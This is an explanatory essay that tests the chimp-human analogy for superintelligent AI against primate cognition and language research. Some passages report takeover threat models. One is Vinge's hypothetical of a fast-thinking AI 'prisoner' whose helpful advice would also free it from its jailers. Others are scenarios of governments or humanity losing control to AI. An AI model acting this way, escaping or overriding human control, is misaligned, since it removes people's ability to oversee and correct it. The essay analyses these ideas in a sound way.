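# Does the gap between chimps and humans tell us what smarter-than-human AI will be like?

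## What is the chimp analogy, and what is it used to show?

The chimp analogy, in its simplest form, is the claim that smarter-than-human artificial intelligence (AI) will stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees. Smarter-than-human AI, which many writers call superintelligence, means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work. Philosophers, computer scientists and heads of companies have drawn such comparisons for almost forty years, often as a warning and sometimes with dogs or gorillas in place of chimps. The analogy also has critics. In his 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding calls it false in many ways, arguing that nobody can take the step from chimps to modern humans a second time.

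Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. The chimp and human lineages split about six million years ago, according to Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree*. A chimp's brain has a volume of roughly 400 cubic centimetres and a human's roughly 1,300, a little over three times as much. Flattened out, a human's cerebral cortex, the outer layer most involved in making new associations, would cover four sheets of typing paper and a chimp's would cover one, according to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. The proportions inside the human brain are less remarkable than people once supposed. Barton and Venditti, whose research *Gorillas Agree* describes, analysed five data sets and found that human frontal lobes are not unusually large given the size of the other brain structures.

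These differences are modest compared with the difference in what the two species do. Chimps use sticks and stones as tools, while humans have physics, parliaments and power stations. Much of the analogy's appeal comes from that mismatch. If a threefold increase in brain volume was enough to separate a physicist from a chimp, then an equally modest-looking improvement in a machine might open a similar gap between it and the physicist.

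### Four claims in one comparison

People who use the analogy are usually making several claims at once, and they seldom say which. There are four:

1. AI will make a leap in ability like the one from chimps to humans.
2. AI will be as incomprehensible to humans as science and politics are to chimps.
3. All humans, from the least to the most gifted, sit close together on a long scale of possible ability, and most of the scale lies above them.
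4. AI will gain power over humans suddenly, as humans did over other apes.

The claim about sudden power relies on what AI researchers call takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff can be sudden or gradual, but even a sudden one would not necessarily bring power, because a machine could become very capable in an afternoon without controlling anything.

Any one of these claims could be true with the other three false. Suppose AI improves over a century until it does things no human can do, but people can read and follow an account of every advance and keep control throughout. Suppose also that the machines end up only as far above the best humans as the best humans have always been above the worst. Then the leap in ability has happened, but the other three claims are false. AI could also be incomprehensible without a leap in ability, because a machine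 might be mediocre at most work and still reason with concepts that nobody can translate.

The claim about the human range is only about the scale of intelligence. Intelligence far above Einstein's may be possible even if no machine ever reaches it, perhaps because that would take too much energy or data. Machines could also gain power suddenly without being brilliant or mysterious. A government could put machines with the abilities of a competent officer in charge of its weapons and electricity grid and lose control of them within a week. We would learn nothing from their success about where humans sit on any scale.

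Separating these claims matters because people tend to count evidence for one as evidence for the rest. If an AI produced a proof that no mathematician could follow, that would be relevant to whether we could understand smarter-than-human AI, but it would not show that takeoff will be fast.

### From dogs to chimps, 1987 to 2026

One of the best-known early versions of the analogy uses dogs instead of chimps. In an interview in the August 1987 issue of Omni magazine, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, was asked about friendship with a robot. Shannon could easily imagine it, saw no limit to what machines might do, and could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans" (Liversidge 1987, *Profile of Claude Shannon*). The popular form of the quotation adds that Shannon is rooting for the machines, and TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer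 Claude Shannon* still printed it that way in August 2026. In the fuller text of the interview, Shannon said he was "rooting for machines" in reply to an earlier question, about whether the growing strength of chess computers was depressing. The remark about dogs was a friendly guess about ability and didn't mention a sudden loss of control.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the comparison in a forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030 and to open a period as unlike the human past as humans are unlike the lower animals. He drew on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing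 machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge thought even that dangerous, because a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. Vinge doubted that running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of the dog's own time would produce any human insight. The forecast therefore combines a leap in ability, a future that present-day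 people cannot know, and a change that might come "in the blink of an eye". Vinge acknowledged having "only analogies" for what would happen a month or two after the event, and named just one, the rise of humankind.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the comparison to make a point about power. According to the Oxford Martin School's 2014 announcement of his book *Superintelligence*, people now have more say than many animals do in what becomes of those animals' species, and machines would come to hold the same position over humans. Bostrom's usual example was gorillas, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports the contrast between one primate that dominates the planet and another at the edge of annihilation. This version of the analogy requires only that one side have a large enough advantage, not that AI be incomprehensible. Bostrom also pointed out that the comparison fails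 in one respect, since humans, unlike gorillas, get to make the first move.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, named the worry the gorilla problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Project Syndicate's *Which AI Risks Matter?* explains that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas have ended up marginal. Humans now risk the same outcome by deliberately building AI smarter than themselves.

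The fullest popular statement of the analogy is Urban (2015), *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a long post on the blog Wait But Why. It draws the abilities of living things as a staircase, with chimps two steps below humans. Urban writes that a chimp can become familiar with a skyscraper but can never grasp that somebody built it. A machine two steps above humans would be in the same position towards us, and we could not understand what it does even if it tried to explain. Urban also repeats Vinge's point about speed with a different animal. A chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not work out how to assemble an intricate model with a set of tools, even in a decade. Urban then uses the staircase to describe an intelligence explosion. The machine might need years to climb from the chimp's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it is two above us,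 and by the time it is ten steps up it might be rising four steps every second.

Urban's post thus includes the leap, the incomprehensibility and the sudden climb in a few paragraphs. It also comes close to the remaining claim by calling the gap between chimps and humans tiny on the full scale. That idea is usually traced to Eliezer Yudkowsky's scale, on which the village idiot stands almost next to Einstein. The numbers on Urban's staircase are illustrations that he does not derive from anything. His picture of a machine leaping four steps a second shows what a sudden takeoff would look like, but it gives no reason to expect one.

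Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely more on a general argument about intelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power", and the book's *Resources for Chapter 1* says its questions include what intelligence is, whether machines can have more of it than humans, and whether it has a practical ceiling. They define superintelligence as a machine intelligence that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", as quoted in the review *If anyone builds it everyone dies another semi outsider*. That definition sets the bar just above the best humans and does not require a gap as wide as the one between humans and chimps. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the book's conclusion as loss of control by default, which is a claim about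 power.

Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, has lately done the most to publicize the chimp analogy. In July 2026 he told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years' time and used chimpanzees to explain why, according to an automatic transcript on Cockatoo. He said much the same to the biographer Walter Isaacson on the podcast *The Builders*, which was due to premiere in October, according to Allen's *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (2026). 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports the argument and gives the recording date as 6 August and the broadcast date as 20 October. Musk said that if digital intelligence comes to a million times the total of biological intelligence, humans could no more command it than chimps could command humans. But he said it might have little interest in ruling us, since people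 do not usually interfere with chimps in the forest. In another Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimps are in a nature reserve and humans watch from a distance.

In an older interview, Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk made the same comparison in much darker terms. He said the smarter primate had pushed all the others "into a very small habitat", and few of them were left. Both descriptions fit the same animals, since a reserve is a small habitat. The analogy gives Musk a reason to think humans would lose control, but much less guidance on what would happen to them afterwards.

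### Degree, kind and zero-to-one

Whether a jump like the one from chimps to humans could happen again depends on whether the two differ in degree or in kind. Two creatures differ in degree when one has more of an ability they share, as a fast runner differs from a slow one. They differ in kind, or have a zero-to-one difference, when one has an ability the other lacks entirely, as a bird that flies differs from a mole. A given ability can increase many times, at least until it reaches some limit, but it can go from none to some only once.

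People who use the analogy differ on whether they mean a difference of degree or of kind. Bostrom describes a difference of degree when he writes that humans think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over the generations "far better than any other species". He credits the later growth of human power to technology, farming and denser populations that spread ideas more readily. Urban's staircase also shows differences of degree, with one step above another and many more to climb. But he explains the gap as a difference of kind, saying that human brains contain modules for complex language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning that chimp brains lack. If that is right, a further step of the same sort would require another module that humans lack, and Urban takes for granted that such modules exist.

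Brain anatomy does not settle whether humans differ from chimps in degree or in kind. Volume and cortical area are differences of degree, but *The Emergence of Intelligence* argues that quantity alone seems an incomplete explanation, and that human intelligence arose mainly from the refinement of some specialisation, such as the one for language. Both descriptions could also be correct, if a small difference of degree in the brain pushed our ancestors past a point where an entirely new ability appeared.

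The thesis to test is Vinding's objection that modern humans differ from chimps by two zero-to-one steps, symbolic language and cumulative culture. Symbolic language is a system of learned signs that people can combine without limit to express new and abstract thoughts. In cumulative culture, which Vinding calls "cumulative technological innovation", people improve skills and knowledge over generations beyond what any individual could invent alone. Neither step happened inside a single brain or was complete when the first humans appeared, because both grew out of thousands of years of exchange between people. Vinding argues that because humans have already taken both steps, AI can extend human knowledge and technology, perhaps a long way, but cannot repeat the move from having none to having some. The chimp's bafflement at human affairs is therefore, in Vinding's view, a poor guide to our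 own future, and a sudden takeoff by a single machine is less likely than the analogy suggests. Vinding does not offer this as a reason for complacency about AI. Evidence that chimps already have some language or cumulative culture would count against the thesis, since the human step would then not have started from zero. So would evidence of a further ability, as important as these two, that humans lack and a machine could have.

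## How far do individual chimps and humans differ in mental ability?

If Vinding is right that human power grew out of language and shared culture, a human who had neither should not be far ahead of a chimp. The psychologists Tomasello and Rakoczy, quoted in *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008), imagined a child who survives alone on a desert island until adulthood, and guessed that its mental skills would differ from an ape's "perhaps a little, but not very much". Nobody can run that experiment, and any adult volunteer has had decades of language and schooling. Researchers instead test children before they start school, or give adults tasks in which words are little help, but neither method removes culture completely.

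### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimps, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The chimps lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and were ten years old on average. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward while an experimenter moved it, or judging which of two quantities was larger. The other six were social, and participants had to copy a solution somebody had just shown them, use a hint about where a reward was, or work out what a person was looking at or trying to do.

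The researchers wanted to decide between two explanations of human intelligence. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should lead by about the same margin on everything. If humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another, toddlers should be ahead on the social tasks and level with apes on the physical ones. These are the average percentages of correct responses:

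| | Children | Chimps | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **Social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

This seems to be strong evidence for the special social skills. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add that the scores showed no general factor, meaning no single ability that would make an individual good or bad at everything. They conclude that humans do not differ from apes simply by having "more cerebral horsepower".

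The result is less clear than the averages suggest. The tie on causality depends on one task with a single trial, in which participants had to use a stick to pull in a reward. About 74% of the chimps succeeded, compared with 23% of the children. On the other three causality tasks, the children led by between 10 and 24 points. Herrmann and colleagues noticed this and accepted that humans might be specialised in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The largest social difference was in social learning, which was tested with only three trials per participant. Without social learning, the children's lead on the social tasks falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

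The ages are a bigger problem. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, object that the study compared toddlers with chimps who were mostly adults. The study's researchers chose toddlers because children that age have about the same physical skills as chimps, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007). That makes the study a fair test of whether the two species have the same profile of strengths. But the tie on physical tasks came largely from the choice of age, so it isn't evidence of how adult humans and adult chimps compare.

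In 2014, Wobber and colleagues removed the age mismatch by comparing children and apes who were all between two and four years old. According to Read and colleagues, the children did better on the social tasks at every age. On the physical tasks, the two groups were level at two, after which the children improved and the apes did not. Matching by age has a drawback too, because apes grow up faster. The cognitive scientist Jessica Cantlon told Nautilus that a one-year-old monkey is as good as a three-year-old child at picking the cup with more food. But faster development should favour young apes, so it doesn't easily explain the children's growing lead on physical tasks. Nobody can say how much of that lead came from two more years of conversation with adults.

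### Do chimps have better working memory?

Vinding states that chimps beat humans at working memory, the ability to keep a few items in mind while using them. The idea comes from an experiment that Inoue and Matsuzawa published in 2007, using chimps who already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. Several numerals appeared at scattered places on a touch screen, then white squares covered them, and the chimp had to touch the squares in the ascending order of the hidden numerals. A young chimp called Ayumu got about 79% of trials right with five numerals that stayed visible for only 210 milliseconds. None of nine humans came close. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* quotes Matsuzawa as saying that young chimps' memory for numerals was better than that of human adults.

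But unlike the humans, Ayumu had practised. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people practised the task and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. Read and colleagues report that people whom Cook and Wilson trained on the task reached 90%, against Ayumu's 80%. Ayumu may also have been an unusual chimp, since *Primate memory showdown* (Science News Explores) reports that chimps and people had similar scores over the whole series of tests. Vinding's statement is therefore wrong, or at best relies on comparing a practised chimp with nine unpractised people.

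Chimps do much worse than people on other tasks. Read and colleagues estimate that a chimp can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with the traditional figure of seven, give or take two, for adult humans. Part of their evidence comes from Bossou in Guinea, where wild chimps crack nuts by placing them on a stone anvil and hitting them with another stone. About a quarter of the chimps never learn to do this, although they watch others do it every day. They put the nut on the anvil but hit it with a fist, or they hit it with a stone on the bare ground, as if they could keep any two of the three objects in mind but not all three. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, where tree roots serve as anvils and are always in view, every chimp learns.

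A card game study supports the same conclusion. In *A Species Difference in Visuospatial Working Memory*, Washburn, Gulledge and colleagues had humans, apes and monkeys play a computer version of the children's game in which players turn over cards to find matching pairs. When the cards showed abstract dot patterns, chimps did slightly better than chance with two or three pairs and no better than chance with four. Humans beat chance by a wider margin as the number of pairs increased.

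Völter and colleagues reached a more generous conclusion in 2019. In their study, chimps in a zoo searched a set of boxes for food while trying not to open the same box twice. Some chimps remembered at least their last four choices, and the researchers compared them with schoolchildren. Read and colleagues reply that this compares the best chimps with the average child, and they place chimps closer to children aged three and a half.

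Read and colleagues' estimate probably errs in the other direction, exaggerating the human advantage. Much of it is based on the ages at which chimps and children first manage various tasks, which assumes that a given task needs the same amount of memory in both species. The figure of seven for humans also includes the benefit of tricks such as silently repeating words. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimates that people can hold about four items in the focus of attention. Four for humans and two or three for chimps may be a fairer comparison of the species without language, and would be a real but not enormous difference in individual ability.

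### A scaled-up primate brain

The difference between the two species' brains also looks like one of degree. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. Her method gives about 86 billion neurons for the human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex. Across primate species, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to brain weight. In rodents it rises much more slowly, because species with larger brains also have larger neurons. The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so Herculano-Houzel calls it a linearly scaled-up primate brain. A chimp's brain is about a third as large, so it should have about a third as many neurons.

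Human intelligence may have evolved without a new brain design. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, point out that human embryos produce cortical neurons for longer than other primate embryos do. They also note that the number of cortical neurons predicts how well different species do at general skills, such as holding back a habitual response.

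### A new ability or more of the old ones?

Penn and colleagues think the human mind differs in kind from the minds of other animals, which could be true even if the brain differs only in degree. In their view, many animals are good at perceiving relations between things, such as whether two objects look alike, but only humans can reason about relations between relations. For example, a preschool child understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues believe we also rely on this ability to think about things nobody can see, such as forces and other people's beliefs. They argue that language or culture alone can't explain it.

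Many animals seem to pass tests of this ability. In one common test, the animal sees a sample pair and has to choose another pair with the same relation, so after AA the right answer is BB, not CD. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could succeed just by noticing how varied each display looks. Their best evidence comes from a 2001 experiment by Fagot and colleagues, in which two baboons and two people learned the task with displays of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. The experimenters then cut the sample to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when the icons were different.

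Entropy, information theory's measure of variety, explains the pattern. For *n* equally common, different icons, entropy is log₂ *n* bits, so sixteen different icons have 4 bits and two have only 1. Identical icons have 0 bits however many there are. With two icons instead of sixteen, an animal that goes by visible variety will have no new trouble with "same", but will find "different" much harder to tell from it. A person who has the concept of difference can apply it to just two unlike icons.

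This is good evidence about how two baboons solved one task. Penn and colleagues draw a much broader conclusion, that there is "compelling evidence of an absence" in every other species. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the early experiences that prepare children for it. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimps get better at such problems after learning to use tokens for "same" and "different", as young children do after learning the words. Another reply to Penn and colleagues, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), attributes the apparent break between human and animal minds to the extinction of all the species closest to us, which prevents us from seeing any intermediate steps.

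### Belief revision and pretend juice

Newer experiments give more reason to doubt that there is a sharp break between chimps and humans. In October 2025, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* that chimps change their minds for good reasons. A chimp got a clue about which of two places held food and chose one, then got a clue favouring the other place and chose again. Chimps mostly kept their first choice when the new clue was weaker and switched when it was stronger.

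A harder version tested whether chimps notice that a clue has lost its value. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a summary of a conference talk on this research, describes how 22 chimps chose a location after hearing something rattle there or seeing food through blurry glass. The experimenter then took out a stone that could have made the noise, or revealed that the "food" was a picture of an apple glued to a screen. Chimps switched to the other location more often after this than when the clue still held, for example when the experimenter took out a leaf, which could not have rattled. Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that none of them had thought the chimps could do it.

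A clue about how far to trust another clue is close to what Penn and colleagues mean by a relation between relations. Someone who agrees with them could answer that a chimp only has to learn that stones rattle and aren't food, without thinking about its own beliefs. Schleihauf and colleagues think the chimps represent the evidence explicitly and weigh it. The stone test makes that more plausible, because a simple attraction to the strongest signal would not explain the result. But the test doesn't show that chimps could use the same skill on an abstract problem.

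Penn and colleagues also say that only humans imagine impossible scenarios. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye, February 2026) describes experiments in which Kanzi correctly pointed out where pretend objects were, such as imaginary juice that an experimenter had "poured". The animal-cognition specialist Antonio Osuna Mascaró, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2026), calls the study some of the clearest evidence so far that another species can keep an imagined situation apart from the real one. In Live Science's *Kanzi the bonobo could play pretend*, the psychologist Paul Harris was more cautious, noting that Kanzi followed a game that people had set up, whereas two-year-old children routinely start such games themselves.

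Kanzi was also a single animal with a very unusual upbringing among humans, and nobody can repeat the tests with him because he died in March 2025. One ape's success is enough to refute the claim that no ape can do something, but it doesn't show what apes normally do.

### More information capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi explain such partial successes by arguing that apes have the same basic abilities as humans but less information capacity, which is the amount of information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. If so, humans should do better even on simple tasks that don't involve language or social life, and they often do. In one task, animals find food by picking the odd one out of three objects. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimps needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys 3,508, while children aged three to five needed 203 on average. People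 can learn to recognise more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000.

The most important part of their argument is that more capacity can produce a new ability. Suppose a learner sees the sequence ABAB. Anyone who can remember four items can notice that AB repeats. A learner who can remember only three sees ABA or BAB, neither of which contains the repetition, and would never find this pattern even if they were good at finding patterns. An analogy such as "dog is to doghouse as bird is to nest" also requires holding four items in mind at once. If chimps can usually hold two or three items and humans about four, that small difference in memory would be enough to make analogy easy for humans and nearly impossible for chimps.

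Computer science has a similar result. A computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can recognise only the simplest patterns, which need a fixed amount of memory. For example, it can't check whether the brackets in an arbitrarily long formula match. With somewhat more memory, it can recognise a new type of pattern.

The capacity explanation has weak points. If Ayumu could remember the positions of five numerals, a lack of room for four items can't fully explain why chimps struggle with analogies, unless remembering items is much easier than reasoning about them. Chimps also matched toddlers on physical tasks, where greater general capacity should have helped the children. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that learning by watching is especially demanding, because the learner has to keep up with somebody else's pace. They also admit that information capacity is hard to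 measure directly, and until somebody does so, almost any partial success by an animal will seem to fit their theory. Still, the capacity explanation fits the brain evidence and the newer ape experiments better than the idea that chimps have no abstract reasoning at all.

### If ability could be scaled up further

The two explanations lead to different expectations about a mind with much more ability than ours. If Penn and colleagues are right, the individual human brain went through a zero-to-one step, in addition to the two that Vinding describes. A larger or faster version of the human mind would then reason about relations better than we do, but it would not make another step of that kind. That would require a way of representing the world that humans lack, and Penn and colleagues give no reason to think one exists. Adding another layer of relations wouldn't count, because people can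 already do that, if slowly.

If humans owe their abilities to greater capacity, the chimp analogy looks much stronger. A mind that could hold forty items at once might notice patterns that no human would ever see, just as a mind with room for three misses the pattern ABAB. Under the space hierarchy theorem in computer science, computers with enough extra memory can always solve problems that computers with less cannot, however much memory they start with. Cantlon and Piantadosi see something similar in artificial neural networks, some of which get only a minimal score on certain tasks until they have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. On other tasks, performance improves smoothly as networks grow, so more capacity does not always lead to a leap. The theorem also guarantees only that harder problems exist, not that solving them would be useful.

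Humans, unlike chimps, can also use writing to work with patterns that are too big for their working memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi give the example "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", a grammatical sentence that most people can't understand when they hear it. With pencil and paper, a reader can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator, and the senator laughed. A machine with a larger memory would therefore gain less of an advantage over us than our larger memory gave us over chimps.

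## Is symbolic language an all-or-nothing ability?

A reader with a pencil can untangle the sentence about the senator because English has rules for putting one clause inside another. Vinding counts having such a language as a zero-to-one difference between humans and chimps, but apes are much better at some parts of language than at others.

### How a few signs become an unlimited language

*Naming a Structured World* describes three features that the linguist Charles Hockett thought only human language has. People can talk about things that are far away or long past. They can say things nobody has said before. They also build language in two layers. Meaningless sounds form words, so the same three sounds give "cat", "act" and "tack", and words form phrases whose meaning depends on the words in them.

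Words also get meaning from one another. A child can't learn "Tuesday" by having someone point at one, and instead learns where it comes among the other days. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon built his 1997 book *The Symbolic Species* on this idea, and Vinding cites the book in support of the zero-to-one claim. For Deacon, a dog that runs to the door at the word "walk" has linked a sound to an event, and the link will fade if the walks stop. A symbol keeps its meaning when the thing is absent, because it belongs to a system of symbols.

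Suppose a species has 12 calls, the number of main call types in chimps. If callers only use them singly, they have 12 messages. A rule that lets them join any two different calls adds 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, for a total of 144 messages. If callers can also join pairs to other calls or pairs, the number of possible messages becomes unlimited, because they can always make a longer message by adding another call.

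English has a rule like this for the word "great". Klinedinst (2025) explains in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that speakers can put it before "grandmother", then before "great grandmother", and so on without limit. Few people have met a phrase with nineteen "greats", but anyone can work out what it means. Linguists call a rule recursive if it can apply to its own results. They call a system compositional if the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and how they are combined. A language of 144 messages could be compositional without being recursive, and much of the disagreement about apes concerns that difference.

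### One mutation or many?

The linguists Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky think the capacity for language arrived in a single step. They reduce grammar to one operation, called Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can be merged again. There seems to be no halfway stage, since a rule either applies to its own results or doesn't. *Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach* (2019) similarly argues that an infinite language can't develop step by step from a finite one. In *The mystery of language evolution* (2014), Berwick, Chomsky and several colleagues also argued that words could not have evolved from animal signals. They wrote that animals refer at best to things they can observe and, with a few rare exceptions, never combine signals to create new meaning.

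Critics doubt that one mutation could do so much. A mutation with an enormous benefit would spread easily, but mutations with small benefits are far more common, so complex abilities usually evolve through many of them. The first person with Merge would also have had nobody to talk to. Chomsky can reply that Merge was useful for thinking before anyone used it for talking. *An Evaluation of Universal Grammar and the Phonological Mind* (2016) objects that nobody can test the claim that Merge forms all languages, because its defenders can always add assumptions to save it.

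Piantadosi (who also proposed the capacity explanation, with Cantlon) and Evelina Fedorenko have suggested how a gradual pressure for more signals could produce an unlimited language. A species that needs ten signals can manage with a list. If it needs ten thousand, a short rule is simpler, and a short rule that produces that many will often have no stopping point. *Infinite Generation of Language* quotes this argument and rejects it. But the lack of a halfway stage is a weaker objection than it seems. A rule may be all-or-nothing in principle, but the number of times a speaker can apply it before losing track is a matter of degree. If our ancestors could manage one clause inside another, and much later two, their language would have grown gradually even if the rule itself appeared at once.

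Deacon thought that using symbols was a real threshold, but that brains and language then gradually shaped each other over some two million years. He also thought that two laboratory chimps, Sherman and Austin, had crossed the threshold after long training on which symbols go together. When researchers later gave them symbols for new foods, the chimps fitted these into the system with hardly any errors. Vinding cites Deacon's book for "zero", but in it Deacon credits both chimps with some ability to use symbols, which they gained only with a great deal of human help.

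### What apes learned from people

Washoe, the first chimp to learn American Sign Language, acquired more than 100 signs, according to an essay by Sonia Schmidt. She became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Terrace, Petitto and colleagues pointed out in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979) that somebody had just asked her what was there. She may simply have named the water and then the bird.

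Terrace had a chimp of his own, Nim, who lived with human families and teachers from the age of two weeks and learned 125 signs. In about a year and a half, his teachers recorded more than 19,000 sign combinations of over 5,000 types. At first, these looked like grammar. In two-sign combinations, for example, Nim put "more" first 974 times and second only 124 times. But unlike children's utterances, his did not get longer on average over 19 months. The longest had 16 signs but only five different ones, all used to ask for an orange.

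Videotapes further weakened the case that Nim was using language. On the tapes, 87% of his utterances came straight after a teacher's, and 39% of those repeated all or part of what the teacher had just signed and added nothing. Such repetitions therefore made up about a third of all his utterances on the tapes, compared with 18% for children at a similar stage. Terrace and colleagues then watched two films about Washoe. In the longer one, a teacher had either prompted each of her combinations or signed something similar first.

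Deciding what counts as a prompt takes some judgement, so Yang (2013) devised a statistical test of whether a speaker combines words freely, in *Ontogeny and phylogeny of language*. In English, "a" and "the" can both come before almost any singular noun. Small children use only 20 to 40% of their nouns with both, which led some researchers to conclude that children just repeat phrases they have memorised. But Yang noticed that the figure for a large collection of printed English is only 25%, though professional writers surely know the rule, because most nouns don't come up often enough to appear with both words.

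Yang therefore calculated how many nouns should appear with both if the speaker combines them freely. Let *p* be the share of word pairs that contain a given noun, *d*₁ and *d*₂ the shares that begin with "a" and "the", and *s* the number of pairs in the sample. The chance that the noun appears with both is

1 − (1 − *d*₁*p*)ˢ − (1 − *d*₂*p*)ˢ + (1 − *p*)ˢ

The two subtracted terms are the chance that the noun never follows "a" and the chance that it never follows "the". Both include the case where the noun never appears at all, so the last term adds the probability of that case back once. If a noun has a 1% chance of appearing in each of 200 pairs, and "a" and "the" are equally common, the chance that it follows both at least once is only 40%.

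The formula's predictions, averaged over all nouns, matched the speech of very young children almost exactly. Yang applied it to eight types of combination that Nim made, such as "give" or "more" with another sign. Nim had few signs and made thousands of combinations, so he should have scored very high if he was combining signs freely, but he scored far lower (*P* < 0.004). Nim's narrow interests might explain part of the gap, although toddlers have narrow interests too. A bigger limitation is that the test covers only one chimp and his teachers, because Nim's signs were the only public collection of their kind.

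The most successful ape was Kanzi, the bonobo from the experiments with pretend juice. *Bo-NO-bouba-kiki* describes how he communicated by pointing at a board of 395 abstract symbols. Linguistic Discovery's *Did Kanzi the bonobo understand language?* reports that he settled on putting the verb first, as in "hide peanut". But he used this order whether the noun did the action or received it, so it didn't show who did what to whom.

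Kanzi understood much more than he could express. When he was eight, researchers gave him 660 spoken instructions in English, and he did better than a two-year-old child, according to KUNR (2026). He could tell "put oil in tomato" from "put tomato in oil", as *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* notes. Schoenemann (2022), in *Evidence of Grammatical Knowledge in Apes*, found that he did far better than chance on reversible sentences like these, so he must have been using word order.

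But Kanzi had great trouble with requests such as "Fetch the oil and the tomato", where a listener has to treat "the oil and the tomato" as a single unit, the thing to fetch. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* reports that Kanzi's accuracy fell steeply on the 18 requests of this kind that Robert Truswell examined. Truswell had predicted that a listener who can't form the unit would ignore the oil, ignore the tomato, or bring both by luck, each a third of the time. Poor memory for objects can't fully explain the trouble, because "put oil in tomato" also mentions two objects. Kanzi may sometimes have thought he had finished after bringing one thing, but the result is what one would expect from an ape who understood sequences of words but not units inside other units.

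### Combinations of calls in the wild

Washoe, Nim and Kanzi all learned signs that humans had invented. In 2025, two teams reported that wild apes combine their own calls in meaningful ways. Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend (2025), in *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos*, distinguish trivial combinations, in which the parts simply add their meanings, from nontrivial ones, in which one part changes the meaning of the other. Berthet (2025), in the abstract of the talk *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, gives the examples "blond dancer" and "bad dancer". A blond dancer is both blond and a dancer, but a bad dancer is someone who dances badly and may still be a good person.

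Berthet spent five months recording bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Scientific American's *Bonobos’ Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*. For each of 700 recordings, she noted 300 details, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted. The researchers made a statistical map that placed calls from similar situations close together. A peep seems to mean something like "I would like to", and a whistle "let's stay together". But bonobos use a peep followed by a whistle in delicate social situations, such as sex or displays of dominance. The map suggested that four combinations were compositional, three of them nontrivially.

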